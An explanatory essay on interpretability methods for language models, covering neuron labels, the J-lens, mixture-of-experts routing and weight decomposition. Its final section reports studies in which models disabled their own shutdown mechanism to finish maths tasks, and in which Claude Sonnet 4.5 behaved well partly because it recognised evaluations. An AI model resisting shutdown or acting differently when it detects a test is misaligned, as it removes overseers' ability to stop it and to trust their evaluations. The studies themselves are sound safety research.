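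Huang and colleagues then gave these descriptions two harder tests. The first checked whether a neuron fired on all the texts that fitted its description and on no others. The second checked whether the neuron had the causal effect its description implied. If a neuron represents the year in a sentence, for example, then copying its activation from a sentence about 1975 into one about 1985 should make the model behave as if the year were 1975. Even the descriptions with the highest scores made many errors in the first test, and in the second, copying the neurons' activations had little or none of the predicted effect. A description can therefore fit the passages that activate a neuron most and still be wrong about what the neuron does in the model.

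Automated descriptions later improved. By 2024, researchers had generated them for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a sample, the automated descriptions scored slightly better than human-written ones (0.61 against 0.55 on average).

Bricken and colleagues also suggested a better test in 2023, which was to replace a unit's activations with those predicted from its label and see how well the model still works. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features this way would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire used a version of this test on neurons.

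### Two signs and many experts

Neurons in most recent language models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons described so far. Each one takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and about −7.9 when u is −2. The neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by the activation, so it adds the vector in the first case and subtracts it in the second. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often label each separately.

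In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He says the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

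In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Tigges and colleagues tested three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be the wrong units. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, a neuron might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

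### Removing the weak activations

At each layer and token, they first kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router had chosen, and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, as if the model had given each correct token about 6 percent less probability.

They conclude that a neuron exerts most of its influence when its activation is among its highest 3% or lowest 3%. Labels usually fit these strong activations best. If weaker activations contribute little, a label that fits only the strong ones could still describe most of what a neuron does.

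An average over many tokens can hide damage to a particular ability, though. These neurons also have positive activations when g and u are both negative, but the activations are usually small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. If g is −1 and u is −5, for example, the activation is only 1.3. Tigges and colleagues found that they could use these double-negative activations to restore reasoning after the pruning, so some of the weaker activations matter more than you would expect from the change in average loss.

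This experiment shows where to look for a neuron's influence. It needs no labels for the neurons, because the researchers ranked activations by size.

### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron's strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They did this for different texts and grouped similar patterns of connections into modes. A neuron that fires for two apparently unrelated reasons has one mode if the same kinds of neurons drive it and use its output in both cases, and two modes if they differ.

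Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. The rest had a few modes that the method could tell apart. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Modes come closer than the 2023 descriptions did to the third sense of meaning, a unit's role in a computation, because they depend on what happens to a neuron's output as well as on what makes it fire.

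AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Three of the tests of these descriptions were:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: decide from the description whether the neuron fires in a passage | Random text | 95% correct |
| Simulation: predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | No neuron (0%) and the most damage that could be undone (100%) | 73% |
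| Writing: compose text that activates the neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Stronger than any of them |

The 95 percent is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. A judge who knew only that the Colorado neuron responds to "places in the United States" would also do well at telling its passages from ones about cooking or computer code. The share of the judge's picks that are right also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose it fires strongly in 10 of 1,000 ordinary passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both about those 10 and about the rest. The judge will correctly pick 9 or 10 passages and wrongly pick about 50, so only about one in six picks will be right.

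The simulation test is much more demanding. A model given only the description predicts the neuron's activations, and the researchers measure how much of the increase in loss from removing the neuron these predictions reverse. To score well, a description has to give about the right activation at the right tokens. But the score is a percentage of the loss that could be recovered in this test, which may be less than the full increase. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 could be recovered, a score of 73 percent would mean that the description had recovered about 5.8 of the 10.

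The writing test is a small causal experiment, because the researchers changed the input and observed the effect on the neuron. It also used texts other than those the descriptions were based on. These results are much better than those of the 2023 descriptions, which failed Huang and colleagues' tests almost completely. The studies differ in their models, tools and measures, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from clearer neurons and how much from better descriptions.

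### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* what a neuron's vector contributes to the model's answer. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding can give a misleading estimate in early layers, because later layers may transform the vector before it affects the output.

They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which allows for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words at any point in its processing. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation in terms of small nudges. We nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ in every possible direction, record how the final layer changes, and average the results over many positions and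 prompts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ. For a neuron that writes the vector w, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

token scores = unembedding × J_ℓ × w

For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and only the second directly affects the score for "John". A neuron writes (1, 0), so its direct effect on "John" is zero. But later layers copy the first coordinate into the second, at a strength of 0.8 on half of prompts and 0.4 on the other half. The lens gives "John" the average score, 0.6.

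The same calculation shows how averaging can hide a neuron's effect. If later layers copied the coordinate at a strength of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the average would be zero, and the neuron would seem to do nothing. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 could be hard to interpret for a similar reason, because making the model less certain lowers a token's score in one text and raises it in another.

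The average is also noisy because some positions in a text contribute very noisy gradients, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. The result is still one matrix for each layer, so it can't represent an effect that depends on context either.

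### The John neuron

Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" when the model has to name either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would see a neuron that responds to computer security and the New Testament, and might call it hopelessly polysemantic. Its output has an obvious label, but the automated description of when it fires, a kind of description used in much earlier work, doesn't mention John.

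The gate is open only when this neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds its vector with the sign reversed. Suppose the vector lowers the score of "John" by 2 for each unit of activation. At an activation of −3, the neuron raises the score by 6. A researcher who read the vector without checking the activation's sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The John neuron, for example, has two unrelated triggers but adds the same thing in response to both, so it doesn't count as adding unrelated concepts.

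They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This helps with labelling, because a label that held in only one layer would be little help in following information through the model. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still read the knowledge even though it is spread out.

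These results depend on the J-lens, which is designed to find concepts a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such concepts sit on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The lens is therefore well suited to a neuron that adds "John", but less suited to one that helps an attention head count turns in a conversation. Its labels describe what a neuron tends to make the model say, which may not be the neuron's role in a particular computation.

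In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons chosen by their labels are useful. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neuron labels are therefore most helpful to a researcher who has no examples to train on, since one with enough examples can usually train a better detector without knowing what any neuron means.

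### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of removing weak activations in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and calculated how many neurons the model had to keep at each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in all four families of dense models, meaning models without experts:

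| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results show how many labels a nearly complete account would need, but the study didn't test whether the neurons have good labels. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label and we could read one per second, reading the labels needed for a single token would take more than three days. The microprocessor presents the same problem, because a complete account of it exists but nobody can use it.

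Explaining one particular behaviour can take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 200 for subject-verb agreement, but those account for one preference between two verbs, while the 286,000 preserve nearly everything the model predicts at a token. The larger count is therefore an objection to explaining a whole model by reading its neurons, but hardly to explaining one answer that way.

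inneratom-ai also corrects the figure for the Goodfire model. Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons untouched, the shared expert, which processes every token. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. If the study ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same limit. Most of the activations are still dispensable by this test, but the original figure made the model look sparser than it is.

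### What the router contributes

Using a mixture-of-experts model may also affect the labels. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in experts are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models. Each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, which tend to be related in meaning or grammar. Cammarata, however, found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

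Some of the difference could come from how the router sorts tokens. If a neuron fires on "salt" in both recipes and chemistry papers, but the router sends its expert only recipes, the neuron will look specific to cooking. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so in those models much of their apparent selectivity comes from looking at a narrow range of tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

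The label "salt in recipes" would still be correct for the model as it normally runs, since the neuron never gets the chemistry papers. But the label describes the neuron and the router together, and could become wrong if someone changed the router. *The Expert Strikes Back* instead proposes treating a whole expert as the unit and giving it a single label. The explanation would then need far fewer labels, and none for individual neurons.

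There is also older evidence against using neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet lacks the architectural improvements that made InceptionV1 interpretable. That may be right, but then we can't assume that an unfamiliar network's neurons are good units of explanation without checking.

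### Ordinary text and unusual text

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern about the Goodfire studies. People want to interpret language models partly to predict harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Labels that fit familiar text may not help with this, so it matters which texts the researchers used. An explanation should also tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by simply reading the prompt.

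The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, rare tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests testing them on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. For example, a researcher could make up a small world with random rules, list some observations, and ask the model to predict the next one. No label based on ordinary text could mention those rules, although labels such as "repeats an earlier pattern" might still apply.

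The objection is reasonable, and the writing test answers only part of it. The texts that agents wrote went beyond anything in the 10 billion tokens, but in ways the description already suggested. Harmful behaviour might come from a mode that no description mentions, like the rare tornado mode of the Colorado neuron. Someone looking for such a mode would need texts that activate it, and wouldn't find them by following the description.

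*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites two critics of Cammarata's essay from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

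The word "hunch" fits Cammarata's 90 percent better than it fits the measurements by Tigges and colleagues, which came out three weeks after the article. Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because Cammarata counts neurons with an identifiable job, while Hilton is talking about how the model works. Two layers with 4,096 active neurons each have 16.8 million possible connections between them, and we could label all 8,192 neurons without knowing which connections matter for a given answer.

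### Superposition outside the neurons

Even if neurons mostly have sensible labels, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer uses superposition to compress features in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The argument applies to networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

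The residual stream needs much more compression than the neurons' activations do. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and all of them write to a stream with 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. At most 768 of their output vectors could be perpendicular to one another, so the others have to overlap. The activations don't have to fit into so few dimensions.

Linsefors also thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Neurons that are not in superposition can filter out interference from a residual stream whose features are in superposition and produce clean values, as the ReLU did in the triangle of three features. If those values were immediately mixed again across the neurons, the next step would also start with noise. As further evidence, Linsefors notes that a method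 for splitting up a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Not everyone accepts the claim about neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic researchers in August 2026, agrees that the residual stream forces features to overlap, but describes neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context. Some of this disagreement could be about definitions. The John neuron takes part in recalling two unrelated facts, which could count as contributing to two features or, by Shone and Dunlap's standard, as making the same contribution twice.

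If Linsefors is right, researchers can label neurons without a dictionary but may still need one to interpret the residual stream between them. They would also have to deal with interference in the weights between neurons, because the neurons affect one another through that stream. This interference can occur even when both ends of a connection have good labels, as with the large but useless weight from "IN" to "utions".

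### When labels are available but not needed

A causal explanation might not need neuron labels, even if every neuron had a good one. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small chooses a name without labelling any of its neurons, and they wouldn't have had to revise the circuit's steps if someone had later labelled all 36,864. Before using any descriptions, Tigges and colleagues also found which activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by ranking and removing them, and grouped a neuron's uses by tracing its connections.

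The descriptions were useful for predicting what a neuron would do on new text. Without one, we could know a neuron's activation on a million passages and still have no short way to say what to expect on the next. This is a strong reason to label a neuron that an explanation relies on, but it doesn't apply to a neuron that the explanation can leave out or include in a larger group.

Labels for neurons can also be insufficient to explain a model's behaviour. The label "adds John" helps explain how the model names the author of the fourth Gospel, but we also need to know how earlier parts of the model recognised the question and activated the neuron. An intermediate variable such as "the author asked about" might explain more than labels for the individual neurons that represent it.

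Labels based on strong activations leave out the weak ones, which make up the great majority. Bricken and colleagues warned in 2023 that their learned features might be polysemantic at low activations, and the same could be true of neurons. Weak activations can also have a large combined effect. Suppose that 320 strong neurons each change an answer's score by 1, and the other 3,776 each change it by 0.05. If all the effects have the same sign, the strong neurons contribute 320 to the total and the weak ones about 189. If the weak effects have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 3. The experiment on Qwen suggests that weak effects rarely align this much on ordinary text, but its result is only an average.

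A description of the strongest activations can miss neurons that affect a network's accuracy, as the modular addition network shows. In the example with sixteen neurons, the full calculation gave the correct answer a score of 0.693, close to the exact 0.667. If we keep only the three most active neurons, the same answer still scores highest, but its score rises to 0.906 because we have removed two less active neurons that were correcting the total. Someone who checked only whether the answer was right would think these two neurons did nothing, and could not explain why the network's approximation is so accurate.

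How much the unlabelled weak activations matter depends on what the explanation is for. To explain why a model answered "John" on one prompt, we can remove the weak activations and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the explanation can leave them out. But to guarantee that the model will never reveal a password, we would need to know that the weak activations can't combine to produce it on any other prompt. Even accurate labels for the strong activations can't establish that.

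## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Neurons and learned features are ways to describe a network's activations. The weights determine how the network computes those activations, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Goodfire argues that reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. Some researchers there and elsewhere therefore use pieces of the weights as their units of explanation. Ideally, each piece is a small mechanism that the network needs for only some inputs.

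### Features that don't add up

Sparse autoencoders treat a model's activations as the sum of its features. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on splitting weights, argues that this can fail even if every feature is a direction. He imagines a language model that represents a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants by reading along the elephant direction. Others read along the furriness direction, for example to predict trouble for people with allergies. The model uses both sets of directions, but each set already adds up to the whole activation, so together they add up to twice as much.

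A smaller version has two attributes, furry at (1, 0) and big at (0, 1), and one animal, a bear at (0.8, 0.6). When the text is about a bear, a circuit that reads along the bear direction gets 1, one that reads "furry" gets 0.8, and one that reads "big" gets 0.6. But 1 × bear + 0.8 × furry + 0.6 × big is (1.6, 1.2), twice the real activation. A dictionary with all three entries could halve the values to correct the sum, but then a circuit that responds only to bears would seem to get half of its input from "furry" and "big".

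Leaving either the animals or the attributes out of the dictionary doesn't solve the problem. With only animals, the circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand entries, and with only attributes, the circuit for elephant facts has small connections to fifty entries.

Critics replied that if an elephant is just a combination of attributes, then the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq answered that an account written only in attributes would make the elephant circuits very hard to recognise. That seems right if the aim is a short causal explanation. But the thousand animals are a thought experiment, and Bushnaq only guesses that real models often work this way. The proposed remedy is to find the circuits in the weights first, and then see which directions they read from and write to.

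### Two ways to cut up a layer

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest possible piece of a matrix reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. For an input x, it adds (v·x)u to the output. A matrix W is a sum of such components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

There are many ways to split the same matrix. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs 3x + y and x + 3y. Components A and B add up to this layer exactly, and so do C and D:

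| Component | What it adds to the two outputs | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2(x + y) and 2(x + y) | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| B | x − y and y − x | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| C | 3x + y and 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| D | 0 and x + 3y | 0, 4 | 0, −2 |

If the layer only receives these two inputs, A and B are better, because each input needs just one of them but would need both C and D. If the inputs were (3, −1) and (−1, 3), C and D would be better. The best split therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, but we can find it without knowing what x and y stand for.

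### Learning which components an input needs

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a whole language model like this. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD:

1. Write each matrix as a sum of components plus a small leftover. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
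2. Train a second network to give each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
3. Multiply each component by g + (1 − g)r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its predictions with the original ones. Adjust the components and the second network to keep the predictions the same while counting as few components as possible as important.

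The unimportant components must be removable in any combination. Suppose one component adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. This rule also keeps training from producing a separate component for each text that just reproduces the model's answer, much like the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because components made for other texts could be switched on at the same time and would spoil the answer.

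The method went through two earlier versions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which used gradients to estimate each component's influence. Each component was as large as the whole model, so a thousand components took a thousand times the model's memory. The paper tested the method on three toy models, including one with features in superposition and one that spread its representations over several layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switched to the small components described above, learned their importance, and chose r at random. Goodfire said at its release that earlier methods had been too brittle and required too much computation for anything beyond toy models.

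VPD made two main changes. It adds an adversary that searches for the values of r that damage the predictions most, because random values rarely produce the worst combination. It also adds a penalty for components that the model uses often. A penalty that only counted uses would give no reason to split a component that does two unrelated jobs, because one component used 8 times and two components used 4 times each would both have a total penalty of 8. The new penalty grows as n × log₂(1 + n) for n uses, which comes to about 25 for the single component and 19 for the pair.

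### A language model in 9,972 components

Bushnaq and colleagues' model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which they split the 28 million outside the token embeddings. They allowed for 38,912 components, but the model really used only 9,972 of them, and about 205 at any one token.

For comparison, the model has 12,288 MLP neurons, each of which would count as two components, one for reading and one for writing. The components also cover attention. Linsefors cited the low component count as evidence against superposition among neurons, but the count may be low partly because of a flaw in the second layer's decomposition. That layer has only 848 live components, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is somewhat pathological.

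They measured how well the model predicts text when they run different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
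| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

A loss of 2.94 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 20 percent less probability than before. The adversary can make the predictions much worse, which shows that some combinations of supposedly unimportant components matter a great deal. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when every matrix is removed.

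Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack. Suppose 1,000 idle components each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Together they typically change a score by about 0.3, but an adversary that keeps only the positive ones can change it by 5. A model with features in superposition will always have some noise of this kind. How much robustness to require is an open question, so "unimportant" doesn't yet have an exact meaning.

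VPD did better than transcoders at the same level of sparsity when each used its standard training. When transcoders were also trained to match the model's final output, some beat VPD, but only under the conditions used in training. Under other conditions, VPD's error stayed about the same, but the transcoders' error grew by a factor of 3 to 20 because later transcoders had learned to correct the errors of earlier ones.

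### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest routes to this prediction. In one, components in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". In the other, components respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns that could follow it.

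In a test of the first route, removing one attention component from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". The model also predicted "his" when it ran the princess sentence with only the six main components traced for "The prince lost his crown". This suggests that "his" is the default and that the female route overrides it.

Six components are also enough to produce "her" when everything else is switched off. They raise its probability to 0.895, well above its probability in the full model. But when the adversary sets the strengths of the other components, the probability falls below 0.0005. A larger circuit of 150 components, selected with the adversary's help, keeps it at 0.443. Some of the additional 144 components presumably suppress the routes to other words, which the six don't do. The small circuit reasonably answers what is sufficient for "her", but it leaves out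 most of what the model does to produce it.

Bushnaq and colleagues think most published circuits have the same weakness, because few researchers test them against an adversary. But a circuit that fails this test can still be useful, since the combinations an adversary chooses may never arise in normal use.

In a second example, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing two components lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. The model mostly switched to other closing symbols, so these components seem to determine which kind of bracket to close.

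A component can also span several attention heads, the units Wang and colleagues used in GPT-2. In the second layer of this model, one query component and one key component together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query component sharply reduced this attention, while removing most of the others had little effect.

### Cost, settings and scale

The second network, which rates the components, is much larger than the model it helps to explain. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, or 19 times as many as VPD splits. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need an even larger second network.

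The results also depend on settings researchers must tune for each model, especially two learning rates and the penalty on important components. If the penalty is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many components count as important at once.

Nobody has shown that VPD works on a large model. A post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the paper itself covers no model above 67 million parameters. Four months later, *Weights Read and Write Features* described VPD's results on larger models as uninterpretable and poor for editing, though that paper promotes a competing method, so its assessment deserves some caution.

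A commenter on the post also worried that the circuits people most need to understand, such as those for deception, might be active on most tokens. VPD can find components that are active that often, since the query component for recent tokens is important on 97 percent of tokens. But one of the researchers conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits that were all active on every token.

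### Labels after the cut

VPD sets the boundaries between components by testing effects on the output, so no one has to interpret the components until training is over. People still need labels to use the result. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model read up to 30 passages for each of 10,000 components and write a label of about eight words. Some labels left out important facts, such as that a component responds mainly to the start of a text. One component on the princess route is active for female names but also in scientific writing. The interventions show that the route matters whether or not that component has a simple label.

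Labels helped most when someone wanted to change the model. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted it to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, so they picked a component labelled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon" and changed the direction it writes to. This worked, but they had chosen an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results by training only the component whose label mentioned German and nothing else.

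Meaning also had some influence on the boundaries. The researchers added the penalty on frequent use partly because they had noticed components that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, which required some idea of what the components meant. The causal tests also don't determine a single set of boundaries. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting values, the directions that components write to had an average similarity of only 0.48 to their closest match, where 1 means identical. Transcoders scored 0.81 with their usual training and 0.44 or less when trained on the model's output, as VPD is. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally good decompositions.

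Each MLP layer still has neurons in the middle, with one set of components feeding them and another reading from them. The graphs for the princess sentence reduce everything between the two sets to a single number for each connection, which measures how strongly one component influences another but not how the neurons compute the result. Yip and colleagues had to explain this same step in the modular addition network, and did it by treating the neurons as a group. A rough measurement in VPD's model suggests that most pairs of components in the first layer hardly interact at the neurons, so the groups to explain may be fairly small there. Many more pairs interact in the second layer.

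## Shutdown tests and model audits: explanations from behaviour and whole activations

Bushnaq and colleagues divided a small model into thousands of components. Researchers have also answered causal questions about much larger models without dividing them into components. One way is to change the prompt and observe what the model does. Another is to translate a whole activation into a few short passages of English.

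### Why Gemini interfered with its own shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotage attempts to shut them down. In its test, a model solves maths problems at a computer's command line. It runs a program called next_task to get each problem, and has to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warns that the machine will shut down the next time the model runs next_task. A model that carries on as instructed can't submit its answers, and some models disabled the shutdown mechanism instead.

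This looks like self-preservation, but the user had also told the model to do the maths and hadn't made clear which instruction took priority. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a version of the test to compare self-preservation and unclear instructions as explanations for Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour. They first read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. Whenever the model disobeyed an instruction to allow the shutdown, it mentioned finishing the maths or saving its progress in this reasoning.

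A model's written reasoning can omit what drives its decision, so the researchers tested the idea by changing the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run next_task, so even looking at a file first counted as a failure. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| The user warns that a shutdown may come and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
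| The user also gives this priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The user also says that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The model's weights were the same throughout, so the differences in behaviour came from the changes to the test. The last two rows are the most informative because the two explanations predict different results. A model trying to survive should resist more when it learns that it will be wiped, and handing in its maths should give it no reason to accept a shutdown. If the trouble was a conflict between instructions, the model should comply in both cases, and it did.

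The prompt that gave the shutdown priority also told Gemini to keep running next_task, because the model had sometimes stopped acting, apparently to accept the shutdown. The strict count treated stopping as a failure, so some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may come from the instruction to keep running next_task.

The results also can't rule out a weak preference for survival. Suppose a model follows whichever considerations have the greater total weight. In this invented example, obeying the shutdown has a weight of 5 under the original, unclear instructions and 10 under clear ones, finishing the maths has a weight of 6, and survival has a weight of 2. The model resists under the original instructions (8 against 5), complies under the clear ones (10 against 8), and complies once the maths is done (5 against 2). Setting the survival weight to 0 wouldn't change what the model does in any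 of these cases. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference is possible, and conclude only that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

A commenter on their post objected that "ambiguity" understates the result. The commenter argued that the model resisted because a shutdown would have stopped it from reaching its goal, and that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning here, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish a specific task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation acquired in training, and that the test is not evidence of such a tendency. Both explanations fit the table, but they predict different behaviour on tasks where nobody has mentioned shutdown.

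Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), also describes models as resisting in order to complete the task. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, the rate of resistance changed with how clear the instructions were and where they appeared. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade had also found that clarifying the instructions didn't always end the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own in their version of the test.

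The one named variable in this explanation, the priority of the shutdown instruction, is a property of the prompt, and nobody looked for it inside Gemini. The experiment still meets Woodward's standard for a causal claim because changing the variable changed the behaviour, but it does not show how the network weighs one instruction against another.

### Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

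Two models can behave identically in every test and still work differently, just as clock and pizza networks give the same sums. One model might comply because the user gave the shutdown priority, and another because it detects a test and always behaves well in tests. Both would comply in all 1,000 runs, but only the first would still comply if it did not detect a test.

This possibility is relevant to Gemini. In 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the advance warning, the share rose to 89 percent, though there were far fewer failures.

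Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar case with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 percent. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts, which gave them a direction representing being in an evaluation. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time, so its perfect score had depended partly on recognising the tests.

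The researchers needed a label for only one direction, and they got it from the prompts they used to construct the direction. The label could still be too narrow. If the direction also encoded something related to misconduct, subtracting the direction might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but recommends checking for it.

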